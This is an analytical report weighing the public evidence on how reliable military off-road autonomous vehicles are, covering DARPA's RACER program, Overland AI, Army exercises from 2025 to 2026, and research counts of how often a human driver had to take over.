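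The soldiers started rehearsing on 1 October. The next day, Roaten interviewed Corporal Lameka Bird, who was directing the vehicle back to its base, for *DARPA unmanned vehicle undergoes first integration with US Army MICLIC*. Bird said contractors had needed about an hour to explain the basics of the controls, and she compared the work to a video game. The vehicle can drive itself between waypoints or be driven by a soldier with an Xbox-style controller. The distance, the speed and the share of the approach covered in each mode are unpublished. Davis (2025), in *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise*, an Army video caption, calls the vehicle "semi-autonomous".

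The vehicle had never towed a trailer before. A trailer cuts inside the towing vehicle's turns and can tip on a slope, so a path that is safe without a trailer may not be safe with one. Young told Roaten that the control settings needed adjusting to keep the vehicle and trailer from flipping over. This is ordinary engineering work, but it qualifies DARPA's claim that the software can run on any vehicle with suitable sensors, because engineers may still have to tune it for each vehicle and load.

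The heavy vehicle had nevertheless improved a great deal in two years. In late 2023, according to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), it drove a little over 30 miles in a route-following mode while engineers tested its basic controls. By October 2025, soldiers were setting waypoints for it and having it carry explosives.

The live firing took place on 30 October before an audience that included senior Army leaders and industry partners (Villalobos, 2025, *MARS Project Demonstration*). By then the brigade had had four weeks to rehearse on the base. The event is therefore evidence that the vehicle can do the job after practice, but not that it could do so on its first day at an unfamiliar minefield.

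### Scouting at the National Training Center

In November 2025, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment played the enemy in a mock battle at the National Training Center in California, and its soldiers sent out RACER's light vehicles, two-ton Polaris buggies, to scout. This was probably the most realistic event since 2025, because another unit was trying to win and the vehicles had to go where the battle required.

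DARPA reports that the soldiers assigned the vehicles long-range reconnaissance, and quotes Sergeant First Class Gavin Ros as saying that RACER was "working very well for what we need it to". His comment is hard to judge without knowing what the squadron needed. The 12 or 15 kilometres Young mentioned is how far human scouts go into enemy territory. DARPA does not say how many vehicles the soldiers sent, how far or how fast they went, or how many got stuck.

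The desert was also familiar to the developers, because the training center is at Fort Irwin, where RACER had held experiments in March 2022 and March 2023. The base is very large, so the soldiers may have used ground where the vehicles had never driven, but the developers had had years to learn how the Mojave looks in camera images.

### The figures from Texas in 2023

DARPA gave much more detail about its earlier experiment in Texas. Two teams, led by the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, ran the light vehicles with nobody aboard in a 15-square-mile area with brush, trees, rocks, slopes, ditches and creek crossings. Neither team had worked in the area before or seen sensor data from it, and DARPA allowed no practice before the official courses. The teams completed more than 30 runs of 3 to 10 miles each. The vehicles covered more than 150 miles, or about 240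 kilometres, at up to 30 miles an hour, and did equally well at night.

This was a good test in several respects, because the ground was new and no safety driver could take the wheel. If the teams made only those 30 or so runs and never had to help a vehicle, the distance covered would give 80% confidence that the vehicles averaged at least 150 kilometres between interventions. That is slightly more than the 142 kilometres needed to complete nine in ten 15-kilometre scouting runs without help.

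However, DARPA reported how many runs succeeded but not how many the teams attempted. The average successful run was about 8 kilometres. The published figures would fit a vehicle that needs help every 142 kilometres, which would complete 30 such runs in about 32 attempts, or one that needs help every 10 kilometres, which would take about 67. DARPA presumably has the intervention rate, because Young said the program's second phase had goals for "lower intervention rates". Even if DARPA published it, a single average would combine results from two teams' software, which both teams could change during the experiment.

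The speed figure is also incomplete, because 30 miles an hour is a maximum and the average can be much lower. In *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain*, the test vehicle normally drove at 7 to 10 metres per second but usually had to slow to between 1 and 3 to cross a ditch safely. It sometimes slowed for ditches that did not exist. If a vehicle drives at 10 metres per second but slows to 2 for 20 metres at each of five ditches per kilometre, its average drops to about 7.

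### Driving without GPS or a recorded route

When RACER ended, DARPA said the program's software could drive without GPS or a route mapped in advance. To avoid a tree, a vehicle only has to know where the tree is relative to itself, which cameras and lidar can measure directly. It needs its position on the map to reach a destination given as coordinates, to report where it saw an enemy, or to bring a line charge to the right part of a minefield. Without GPS, its estimate of that position drifts. If the error grows by 1% of the distance travelled, the estimate will be off by 150 metres after 15 kilometres. That error may be acceptable for watching a valley, but it would be far too large for finding a lane through mines.

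DARPA's announcements do not give RACER's actual error or the share of runs that the vehicles made with GPS switched off. Inside GNSS's *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* describes satellite positioning as one input among many, with software that keeps the vehicle moving when the signal disappears. Young also spoke of "decreasing reliance on GPS". Software that can cope with losing the signal is useful to an army even if it uses GPS the rest of the time. But losing the signal for two minutes is much easier to handle than going without it for a whole mission, as a vehicle would under constant jamming.

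A vehicle driving without a recorded route does not repeat a path that someone has already driven, but a person may still give it waypoints. The difficulty then depends on how far apart they are. A soldier who marks a point every 200 metres on a satellite photograph has already chosen a way around a swamp and a place to cross a stream. If the next waypoint is 5 kilometres away, the software has to make those choices itself. DARPA doesn't give the waypoint spacing for either of the autumn 2025 events.

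### Retraining in a day

Young's other main claim was that engineers can retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. Software trained on desert terrain may misjudge wet ferns, for example. To retrain it, engineers collect examples from the new area, label each with the right answer, and adjust the model that judges the ground until its estimates match the labels.

Labeling the examples by hand is slow, so developers of off-road software can have the vehicle label its own data. For example, the vehicle photographs a slope from 50 metres away, then drives over it and records how much it shakes and slips. That measurement becomes the label for the photograph. This works less well for hazards that would wreck the vehicle, because collecting many examples would mean wrecking many vehicles.

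DARPA does not say how RACER achieved its speedup, how much driving the day includes, or how many engineers it takes. Most importantly, it does not say how much better the vehicle drives afterwards, since a developer could retrain a model in an hour and barely improve it.

DARPA could have got that figure from the 2023 experiment by comparing the teams' early runs with their later ones, since both teams arrived with software that was new to the area and could improve it only on site. According to Inside GNSS, the program's last experiment, at Fort Irwin, validated the rapid retraining. A forest or a snowfield where RACER had never driven would have been a stricter test.

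### Overland AI in Georgia and Morocco

Overland AI has taken its ULTRA vehicle to exercises abroad, including resupply tests in July 2025 for mortar crews of the 173rd Airborne Brigade at Vaziani, in the country of Georgia. An Army sergeant's article in Mobility Engineering Technology, *U.S. Army Tests Innovative Autonomous Tactical Vehicle Prototype*, describes the vehicle detecting changes in the terrain and altering its course to find a clear path. One mortarman had trained on it in Germany about two months earlier, and another said he would love to see more of it.

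The only distances and speeds in the article are the vehicle's ratings, a top speed of 35 miles an hour and a range of 100 miles at 20 miles an hour. According to the article, soldiers have complete oversight of the vehicle while it is connected through the internet or satellites, and they can program it in advance to drive to precise locations. The article does not report whether anyone tested the vehicle by cutting the connection.

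Two ULTRAs took part in African Lion, a large US-led exercise in Morocco, between 20 April and 8 May 2026. In a mock counterattack in the Sahara, one fired a remotely operated weapon to suppress the enemy while the other cleared barbed wire alongside soldiers on foot. In a separate defensive mission, one vehicle laid munitions to block an enemy advance. Overland AI told Military & Aerospace Electronics that the soldiers learned within hours to plan missions and command several vehicles by themselves (*Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise*).

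Overland AI also said that the vehicles "navigated" berms, tank walls, minefields and ditches dug to stop vehicles. This could mean that the software detected unmarked ditches and found a way across or around them, which would be strong evidence because ditches are among the hardest hazards to see from a distance. It could also mean that soldiers or engineers, who usually know where the ditches are on a training range, placed the waypoints to avoid them.

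### The xTech competition in Germany

The Army's xTech program awards prizes to companies for promising military technology. During its xTech Edge Strike: Ground competition, held from 3 to 13 March 2026 in Grafenwöhr, Germany, soldiers from the 2nd Cavalry Regiment tested companies' vehicles in a series of infantry tasks on rugged ground. In one category, vehicles had to use their autonomous capabilities to deliver supplies and evacuate a casualty (Saldivar, 2026, *2CR Tests Cutting Edge Robotic Tech During xTech|Edge*).

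Overland AI entered ULTRA in that category, Forterra entered its LANCER, and Dataspeed, which converts vehicles to drive themselves, entered a converted MRZR D4, a light military buggy. A competition provides better evidence than a company's own demonstration because the rivals face the same tasks and someone else judges them. If the soldiers recorded each takeover, the Army may have a direct comparison of three off-road driving systems.

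Saldivar gives no scores, distances or failures. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army tests Polaris autonomous ground vehicles in Germany* relies on information from Polaris. Polaris made the underlying vehicle for all three entries, so it had good reason to want them all to look capable, though no reason to favor one of them.

### Fort Bragg and Fort Knox

In August 2026, the 20th Engineer Brigade tested robotic Ford F-250 trucks, drones and mine detectors during Project Sandhills, an exercise at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Soldiers "built digital routes" and sent the trucks to breach obstacles (Allums, 2026, *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield*). Captain Denny Drummey, the project's operations officer, called the system a "fight-tonight" capability but described the trucks as semi-autonomous. If a soldier draws the whole route, the software mainly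 has to follow it and react to obstacles, which is easier than choosing its own route cross-country.

The Fort Knox experiment of 15 October 2026 looked more ambitious because one operator supervised four RACER vehicles. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes one run. One vehicle climbed a hill, guided by satellite imagery, while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two of the others then moved up in support before a simulated rocket strike on a target about 300 yards away.

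For most of that run, the operator probably supervised only one or two moving vehicles. At 15 kilometres an hour, with three minutes of help every 10 kilometres, one moving vehicle takes up 7.5% of an operator's time, and four take up 30%. The run is therefore weak evidence on whether one soldier can supervise four moving vehicles. Keeping three of them still may be good tactics, since a stationary vehicle is harder to spot, but it also makes the driving easier.

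Campbell and Slayton report that US European Command asked for the experiment, while Tom's Hardware attributes the request to European allies. Jason Gregory, RACER's deputy manager, said the aim was to find out how a unit could use such vehicles and what "relevant technical challenges" there were. That aim is sensible for a proof of concept, as the Army's caption calls the experiment, but DARPA has not listed the challenges it found. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Army held another live-fire demonstration with UGVs in Germany in November.

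### GroundBreaker 1

GroundBreaker 1 was scheduled for mid-October 2026 at Camp Grafton, North Dakota. By early December the Pentagon had apparently published no results, and no public source had clearly confirmed that the event took place on time.

The plan was more open than a single company's demonstration, but it had limits as a test of driving. To enter, companies had to belong to a Pentagon drone consortium and submit a written proposal. The best companies might be invited to bid for a prototype contract. Harper reports that each vehicle had to perform only one of several types of mission, including carrying supplies, disposing of bombs and guarding a perimeter. A bomb-disposal robot with an excellent arm might therefore do well even if it couldn't drive itself.

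The table lists the main events. It has no column for distance driven, average speed or interventions, because the accounts do not include them.

| Event | Vehicles and ground | Task | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaziani, Georgia, July 2025 | ULTRA; off-road training area | Resupply mortar crews | Soldiers used the controls after earlier training; company staff ran the tests |
| Fort Hood, October 2025 | One 12-ton RACER Heavy Platform; rugged ground | Tow a line charge to a minefield | Soldiers used waypoints or a hand controller; contractors taught them |
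| National Training Center, November 2025 | Two-ton RACER buggies; desert | Scout for the opposing force | Soldiers assigned the missions |
| Grafenwöhr, March 2026 | ULTRA, LANCER and a converted MRZR D4; rugged ground | Carry supplies and a casualty | Soldiers put the companies' vehicles through set tasks |
| Cap Draa, Morocco, April–May 2026 | Two ULTRAs; desert | Support an attack, clear wire, lay munitions | Soldiers planned missions after hours of training |
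| Fort Bragg, August 2026 | Ford F-250 trucks; breaching lane | Breach obstacles | Soldiers built the routes; developers worked beside them |
| Fort Knox, October 2026 | Four RACER vehicles; rolling hills | Search for a simulated enemy | One operator supervised and decided on any attack |

### From a successful demonstration to a reliable vehicle

A poor vehicle will often succeed in a short demonstration. On a 2-kilometre drive, a vehicle that needs help every 10 kilometres on average will finish unaided 82% of the time, and one that needs help every 142 kilometres will do so almost 99% of the time. An observer who initially thought either vehicle equally likely should put the chance that it is the better one at about 55% after one success and about 72% after five in a row.

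Those figures assume that the observer sees every attempt. If the organizers allow three tries at each event and announce only that the vehicle made it, the poor vehicle will succeed more than 99% of the time. Five such announcements would raise the observer's estimate only from 50% to 51%. The number of attempts therefore matters more than the number of demonstrations, but the organizers have not published it. One unaided 15-kilometre scouting run completed on the first try would raise that estimate to about 80%, more than five first-try successes over 2 kilometres would. DARPA did not say how far the vehicles drove at the National Training Center, which would have been very useful to know.

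A success is harder to interpret when engineers are present, because they can restart a program, change a setting or notice a dirty sensor, and none of this will show up in a video. Contractors taught the soldiers at Fort Hood, company staff ran the tests in Georgia, and developers worked alongside the soldiers at Fort Bragg. This is proper, since these exercises are largely meant to improve the product. Jonathan Fauth, who planned the exercise in Georgia, described the method: "We break something, we fix it, then we come back and do it again." But a buyer would want to know what breaks and how often.

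Takeovers would be easy to record. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes trials of an MRZR D4, the same model that Dataspeed entered in the xTech competition. Once a trial began, the operators could intervene only by taking full manual control, which ended it, and the researchers logged each trial as a success or a takeover. The vehicle used corrected satellite positioning, so the trials were easier than a mission under jamming, but the Army could keep the same log at any of its exercises.

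The organizers may have good reasons for not publishing details of failures. An enemy could use a list of the hazards that stop a vehicle, and companies do not want rivals to see their failures. These reasons apply much less to the total number of failures. DARPA published the number of successful runs in 2023 without harm, and adding the number of failed ones would not have told an enemy which hazards stop a vehicle.

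The exercises are evidence that the software can work away from its home ground. Software from the University of Washington group and its spinoff company has driven vehicles weighing from under two tons to twelve tons in Texas scrub, the Mojave, the Sahara, the hills of Georgia and a Missouri forest. Even if people helped often in each place, a system that depended on the features of one test site would probably have failed too badly for the organizers to keep inviting it. How much retraining each place required is unknown.

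### What it means that soldiers ran the missions

Supporters have a good answer to the suspicion that engineers run these events behind the scenes. In June 2025 soldiers from four brigades used two ULTRAs for 15 missions at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, by day and by night. The soldiers ran the event "almost entirely" themselves, according to the company's announcement, *Overland AI Demonstrates Soldier-Led Autonomy Across Day and Night Operations* (Soldier Systems Daily, 2025). They checked the vehicles, loaded the munitions, planned the missions and changed some plans partway through in response to enemy activity.

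This is evidence that ordinary soldiers can operate the system, which is part of what robust means. It also makes it less likely that the company picked easy routes. If the vehicles completed all 15 missions without help, a buyer could be 90% confident that they would complete at least 86% of similar missions. But the company says only that it deployed the vehicles across 15 missions, not that they completed them without help, and it does not say how long the missions were.

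The soldiers also did some of the route-finding when they planned the missions. Some operators planned two missions at once with more than 20 checkpoints, in less than three minutes. A real mission would involve planning too, but each checkpoint is a human judgment about where to drive. The result would therefore be better evidence of driving from one checkpoint to the next than of finding a way across country. When an operator changes the plan halfway, an observer also needs to know whether the reason was the enemy or a thicket that the vehicle could not get through.

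Supporters can also point out that Army units have used Overland AI's technology repeatedly. After Project Convergence, an Army exercise in which the company's software drove a small equipment carrier, the 20th Engineer Brigade kept the vehicle for further experiments, according to Defense Advancement's *Full Ground Autonomy Integrated into Army SMET Vehicle for Uncrewed Breaching*. The 173rd Airborne Brigade used ULTRAs in Missouri, Georgia and Morocco. The 36th Engineer Brigade worked with the company's vehicles in Missouri and then its software at Fort Hood. Soldiers would probably be less willing to use the technology again if they had spent an exercise pulling a vehicle out of ditches.

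This is better evidence than a friendly quotation in an Army press release, but it mainly shows that the vehicles are useful. Combat engineers want something other than a person to approach a minefield first, and a teleoperated vehicle could also do that. The 20th Engineer Brigade kept its vehicle with contracted field support from Overland AI, so its experience does not show how soldiers would manage alone. The same few brigades also appear repeatedly, so their soldiers may be more practised than those in a unit receiving the vehicle for the first time.

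A vehicle that stays with a unit could still produce much better evidence than any demonstration. At 12 kilometres a week, it would cover more than 609 kilometres in a year. If it needed help no more than twice in that distance, this would be enough to show with 80% confidence that it averages at least 142 kilometres between interventions. The soldiers would have to record every takeover, and the company would have to leave the software unchanged all year.

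## What trials that recorded failures show

The organizers of recent exercises have mostly published successes. The failures that skeptics cite come from Army tests in 2024 and from robotics papers published in 2025 and 2026. The Army was testing software and vehicles it meant to field, but its officials described the failures without saying how many there were. The researchers counted how often a person had to take over driving, but their courses were short enough to walk in twenty minutes.

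### What the Army saw in 2024

Many of the Army's bad experiences that year involved its own driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK), which it intended to use to drive the RCV. The Ground Vehicle Systems Center, an Army laboratory in Michigan, had worked on RTK for more than 12 years. Yet RTK got its first real test only in 2023, at a base in Kuwait, according to Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach*.

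In spring 2024 soldiers took a newer version to Saudi Arabia, in a convoy system called Expedient Leader Follower. The robotic trucks stopped for speed bumps and bridges. Captain Nathan Amos, the transport vehicle lead for the Army's command in the region, said the software had "a lot of, kind of, bugs". The trucks had to drive slowly, with escort vehicles and a safety driver behind the wheel at all times.

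The trial is only indirect evidence about open country because the trucks were on highways. But the software made the same error that stops a vehicle at the edge of a meadow, and it did so on a much simpler surface. Michael Cadieux, the center's director, said his engineers were refining the rules for when a truck should stop or hand over to its driver. Amos blamed some of the errors on software and hardware that were out of sync, which has little to do with judging terrain. The Army was already retiring the convoy system, although it kept developing RTK.

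Another trial that year, at Fort Irwin in California, took five soldiers to run two RCV prototypes, according to Frontline's *US Army to Limit Early Robotic Combat Vehicle Missions for Soldier Safety*. The soldiers rode behind the robots in a control vehicle. One drove the control vehicle, and two pairs each operated a robot by radio. The radio link only worked at short range, so the crew had to stay close to the robots. Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman, who had just led the Army's planning for new combat vehicles, worried that enemy cannons and anti-tank missiles could reach the crew.

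The trial doesn't show how often the driving software failed, because the five soldiers were teleoperating the vehicles. It is better evidence of how little the Army expected from the software. Major General Glenn Dean and other officials did not expect the first RCVs to have much autonomy, and Breaking Defense reported that soldiers would have to teleoperate nearly every move.

After the off-road software assessment of June 2024, an official said that the Army was making progress but that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). This remark is harder for optimists to dismiss because it was about companies, although the official named no firms and gave no distances.

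Dean had told Breaking Defense that the Army had asked Forterra, Kodiak Robotics, Neya Systems and Overland AI to demonstrate their software that summer at Fort Cavazos (now Fort Hood). He wanted to "benchmark" commercial products. The timing suggests that the June assessment was that demonstration. If so, the official was talking about two of the companies that now make the strongest claims.

Still, "where people think" compares the software with people's expectations. A vehicle that needed help every 5 kilometres would have disappointed anyone who expected 100 but delighted anyone whose expectations came from recent experience in Saudi Arabia.

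Dean made his complaint about "a lot of interventions" on 6 November 2024. The program he ran planned to use RTK, so he was probably describing mainly the Army's software, though he may also have had the June results in mind. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask whether all the RCV prototypes had this problem. Another software evaluation, planned for December, could have helped answer that, but the Army has apparently published no results.

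Since the 2024 tests, the Army has abandoned RTK and turned to commercial software, RACER has run its final experiments, and the companies have had two more years of field driving. The tests are therefore good evidence that off-road software, including some commercial software, was unreliable then, but fairly weak evidence about the vehicles on offer now.

### Takeovers on research vehicles

Only the research literature gives actual counts of failures. In July 2026 a team from Carnegie Mellon University and the robotics company Field AI published *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*. The team sent a Yamaha Viking all-terrain vehicle over five courses, each 250 to 400 metres long and together about 1.5 kilometres. On every course, reaching the goal required more than driving straight at it or following a trail.

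Lidar maps only the nearby ground, so a vehicle that relies on a lidar map will often take an opening that leads nowhere. The researchers used satellite images to find which directions had a way through, then trained software to recognize those directions in ordinary camera pictures. Over the five courses, the software reduced interventions from 16 to two and total time from 504 seconds to 326.

Two interventions in 1.5 kilometres is an average of 750 metres between interventions, but the 80% lower confidence bound on *M*, the true average distance, is only about 350 metres. Even with no interventions, a 1.5-kilometre trial would show only that *M* exceeds about 0.9 kilometres at 80% confidence. The 15-kilometre scouting run requires an *M* of 142 kilometres.

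*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes trials of a similar vehicle from the same university on a 1.4-kilometre course, partly under snow, with trails, tall vegetation and traffic cones. The team compared four versions of its software, apparently over one lap each, and the safety operator stepped in one to four times with each. The team had collected training data at the same site in all four seasons, so the terrain was not new to the software.

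The paper reports that its best version made 80% fewer navigation errors than the worst. Interventions fell from four to one, a drop of 75%, and the 80% figure seems to count a collision twice. The small counts matter more than the exact percentage, because if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split five interventions at least that unevenly more than a third of the time.

The March 2026 tests in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* used a military buggy, the MRZR D4. Researchers from the University of Michigan and the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center had it drive itself up a hill, along a rough ridge and round a banked turn at an off-road park. It made 48 runs of 20 to 30 seconds each, and the safety driver had to take over once.

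That result sounds much better than the other two, but the buggy had a much easier job. The researchers had already surveyed the terrain by drone and marked the trees on a map by hand. The buggy located itself by corrected satellite positioning, accurate to about 4 centimetres, and had no other sensor, so it could not have detected a fallen branch. The trial therefore tests whether software can control a vehicle on rough ground that has already been mapped, which is only part of driving cross-country. The researchers also repeated or discarded any run in which they judged that the driver had taken over too early. That is reasonable when comparing two steering programs, but it would inflate a reliability figure.

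The table gives the results for each version of the software. The distance for the MRZR is an estimate based on its speed and the duration of the runs.

| Study | Vehicle and ground | Distance per version | Average speed | Interventions, by version | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Distilling Global Traversability Priors* | Yamaha Viking; trails and obstructed ground | 1.5 km | 10–17 km/h, including corrections | 16, 8, 6, 2 | Dead ends; failure to leave the trail when necessary |
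| Triest and colleagues | Full-size all-terrain vehicle; snow, trails, vegetation | 1.4 km | 16–19 km/h | 4, 2, 1, 1 | Cones; vegetation out of the camera's view |
| *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* | MRZR D4; steep hill and rutted ridge | Just under 3 km | 14–20 km/h | 1, 0 | Slid toward trees |

Ten versions of the software drove about 17 kilometres in total. A test would have to be at least 229 kilometres long to show an *M* of 142 kilometres, and a single version would have to drive all of it.

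The RACER teams have published little of this kind. *Long Range Navigator (LRN)* (2025), co-written by Byron Boots of Overland AI, is one exception. It describes a demonstration in which the 12-ton RACER Heavy Platform needed no interventions and drove faster than it did with the comparison software, but notes that this was a sample of one.

The Carnegie Mellon team later trained its own copy of the LRN method for the Yamaha, which needed eight interventions in 1.5 kilometres. The vehicle, terrain and training data all differed from the original trial's, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it is a good reason not to conclude much from one clean run.

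The number of operators an army needs also depends on how long each takeover lasts. With an intervention every 750 metres, four vehicles travelling at 15 kilometres an hour would need 80 takeovers an hour. At three minutes each, these would take four hours of work, enough to occupy one operator per vehicle. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*, however, most takeovers involved less than 20 seconds of manual driving. At 20 seconds each, 80 takeovers would take about 27 minutes, and one busy operator might manage all four vehicles. The forest robots' operators were close by, though, and a remote operator would probably be slower.

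The European Land Robot Trial could provide a fairer comparison, because teams bring their robots to the same event. Shephard's *Uncrewed ground vehicles put to the test as NATO eyes autonomous shift* reports that NATO researchers who want common UGV standards for multinational forces have influenced the trials. Scores from the 2026 event do not appear to be public.

### Why the vehicles failed

Developers have made clear progress against needless stops and dead ends. There is less evidence of progress with unfamiliar objects, blind spots, loss of grip and equipment faults. Nearly all the evidence comes from developers comparing two versions of their own program at one site, so it doesn't show how quickly the whole field is improving.

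In Saudi Arabia, Jiao and colleagues tested software that assessed terrain only by its shape and recorded 11 interventions per lap, eight of them for needless stops. Their improved version made no needless stops. It sent images made from the robot's lidar data to GPT-5, one of OpenAI's large general-purpose models, when the shape-based software could not find a path, for an estimate of how much power, shaking and wheel slip to expect.

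The robot no longer stopped needlessly, which is probably the most encouraging result in the literature, but an army could not use this system as it stands. The robot reached GPT-5 over an internet connection, which an enemy can jam, so a military vehicle would need a capable model on board. The robot also steered with a teach-and-repeat system, which is designed to retrace a route that a person has already driven.

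Dead-end interventions fell from 16 to two on the same five courses, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Triest and colleagues saw a similar effect in the snow, where the next waypoint lay directly beyond vegetation that the camera could not see. The version that used only what was in its map treated the hidden ground as passable, drove toward it and got stuck. Versions trained to predict unseen ground from its surroundings took a longer route on the trail.

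Cones were a problem in the same trial because the training data contained none. One version of the software drove into them, and another could not tell them apart from the tall vegetation beside the trail. The version that avoided every man-made obstacle predicted a range of possible penalties for each patch of ground and planned its route using the high end of that range. The range was narrow for ordinary trail, so the penalty stayed low. It was wide for cones, which the software did not recognize, so the vehicle drove around them. The software also accepted less risk as the vehicle sped up and more when the vehicle was not making progress.

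That caution lowered the average speed by about 6%, which seems well worth it. But the evidence is limited to one lap and a few cones, and a battlefield has wire, craters and wrecked vehicles that may not be in anyone's training data either.

Some failures occur because the sensors never detect the obstacle. In *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), a robot needed eight interventions on a long route. Two were for small trees that were outside the camera's view and hidden from the lidar by the pillars supporting the robot's sensors. After further tests in the area, the researchers concluded that hidden obstacles were a main cause of failure. More sensors would help, and so would software that retains sensor data from a few seconds earlier. The Carnegie Mellon team's software also lacks this kind of memory, so it loses track of a promising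 opening as soon as the opening is out of view.

Five of the other six interventions on that route happened because the tires could not grip wet ground, even when the software drove gently. In the sixth, the planner had smoothed out two tight turns between trees. Better tires would prevent some of the traction failures. Software can also slow down or choose a drier route, but only if it can detect in advance that the ground is slippery.

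The MRZR's one failure was also a loss of grip. The buggy was driving at 5 metres per second when it slid left after the ridge, missed the banked turn and headed for the trees. The program in control assumed that all four wheels stay on the ground. A newer program, which models the suspension and allows for wheels lifting off, had no failures in its 24 runs. But even if the two programs were equally good, a single failure would have occurred with the older one half the time.

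The same study's 9,900 simulated runs are stronger evidence. The newer program succeeded more often than the other in 52% of the comparisons and less often in 8%. Both programs did badly near 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour), and neither could drive the harder of the two routes in reverse at any speed without hitting an obstacle. Both had a perfect map and the vehicle's exact position throughout, so control at speed is still a problem even without perception errors.

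Equipment faults seldom appear in tables of interventions, perhaps because engineers fix them before the counted run begins. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of such faults in a one-fifth-scale truck that drives off road at 6 to 10 metres per second. Heat slowed the onboard computer until navigation failed, and on one deployment it shut down the router and cut the communication link. Direct sun blinded the camera, and recording too much data at once crashed the sensor software. The team spent much of its effort finding out why runs had failed.

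Some of these faults are specific to small trucks, because a full-size vehicle can carry a cooled, shaded computer case, as RACER's do, but others are not. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026), which tested a robot running Army Research Laboratory software at up to 2 metres per second, reports that hardware integration, coordination between software modules and unusual cases are the main problems in real off-road driving. Amos made much the same complaint about the trucks in Saudi Arabia. Such faults are a particular worry for robustness because an ordinary platoon has no engineer to restart a crashed sensor driver.

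None of the three studies of full-size vehicles lists ditches or deep mud as a cause of failure. This probably reflects the choice of courses more than the quality of the software. Rana and colleagues note that crashing a full-size vehicle is costly enough to make testing near its limits difficult. The published counts may therefore leave out two of the hazards that matter most to a military buyer.

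### Whether commercial software does better

Companies can reply that none of this evidence is about their products. RTK was a government project, and the research vehicles ran experimental software that small teams had trained on little data (about four hours of driving, in the case of Triest and colleagues). In 2024 one industry source asked Breaking Defense whether the government could build a self-driving car, or whether commercial firms could build something better. The Senate Armed Services Committee was sympathetic, and pointed to several commercial products that already offered "advanced ground autonomy".

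The best support for this reply is RACER's roughly 30 successful runs in Texas in 2023, which averaged about 8 kilometres. If the vehicles had needed help every 750 metres on average, like the best version in the July 2026 study, only about one 8-kilometre run in 43,000 would have succeeded. Even if they had averaged 2 kilometres before needing help, 30 successes would have taken more than 1,600 attempts. So unless DARPA counted runs in which someone helped the vehicle, either RACER's software was already far better than the later research prototypes or the ground in Texas was far easier. Probably both are partly true, because the Carnegie Mellon team chose courses where software that looks only a short way ahead would fail.

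However, the official who said that industry was "nowhere near" where people thought spoke several months after those runs. The Army was apparently still disappointed with commercial software in June 2024.

Research and commercial software are also less separate than the reply suggests. Field AI sells robot software, and its employees co-wrote both of the studies with all-terrain vehicles. One of the four versions that Triest and colleagues tested took its rules for judging terrain from TerrainNet, an earlier method that Boots helped develop. That version was the fastest and had one collision. The companies have presumably improved on such methods since, with more data and more engineers, but they started from similar ideas and face the same grass, blind spots and wet ground.

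Software can also perform better in research trials than it would in service. The vehicles drove on sites their developers knew, engineers were present, and a safety operator usually stepped in only under narrow rules. A commercial vehicle in an unfamiliar forest with a tired crew would have none of these advantages.

Comparing takeover counts from 2024 with new ones would settle most of the dispute. The Army could publish the counts from the June 2024 assessment, with company names removed, and then run today's software over the same courses under the same rules. If commercial vehicles now perform much better than they did in 2024, takeovers per kilometre will have fallen sharply.

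A company could also respond to the research papers without waiting for the Army. To show with 80% confidence that its vehicle averages 7.5 kilometres between interventions, ten times the 750 metres of the best version in the July study, it would have to drive the vehicle about 12 kilometres over comparable, unfamiliar ground without an intervention. Someone outside the company would have to choose the route and count the interventions. At 15 kilometres an hour, the drive would take less than 50 minutes.

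## What Army cancellations and military purchases show

Cancellations and purchases don't by themselves show whether the self-driving software works. A buyer may cancel a vehicle that drives well if it costs too much, or buy one that often needs help if it is useful anyway. Skeptics nevertheless cite the cancelled Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) as a sign that the software doesn't work, and vendors cite new contracts as a sign that it does. Outsiders might still learn something from these decisions, because Army officials have presumably seen the Army's unpublished takeover counts, and Marine buyers have presumably seen some for the vehicles they ordered.

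### The Robotic Combat Vehicle from 2019 to 2025

In January 2019 the Army planned three sizes of RCV, according to the Congressional Research Service. The light version would weigh no more than 10 tons and be "expendable", meaning the Army expected to lose some in combat. The medium version, at 10 to 20 tons, would be more durable. The heavy version, at 20 to 30 tons, would carry weapons able to defeat any known enemy armored vehicle. Soldiers riding in other vehicles would control the robots, and the Army hoped better navigation software might eventually let one soldier control several.

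The RCV began as a set of experiments and was not yet a program of record, a purchase with its own approved requirement and budget line. The Army paid for them through Other Transaction agreements (OTAs), contracts outside the usual procurement rules. In January 2020 it announced that QinetiQ North America would build four light vehicles and Textron four medium ones. In August 2023 the Army's acquisition chief, Doug Bush, postponed the medium version to concentrate on the light one, according to Roque's *US Army ‘defers' Robotic Combat Vehicle-Medium fleet development*.

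In its March 2024 budget documents, the Army changed the design again, replacing the three sizes with one vehicle on a common chassis that included elements of the medium version. Teams led by McQ, Textron, General Dynamics Land Systems and Oshkosh Defense competed to build it. The Army planned to choose a team around March 2025, decide on production in fiscal 2027 and equip a first unit in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. Even if the Army had kept to that schedule, soldiers would have received the vehicle almost nine years after the first plan.

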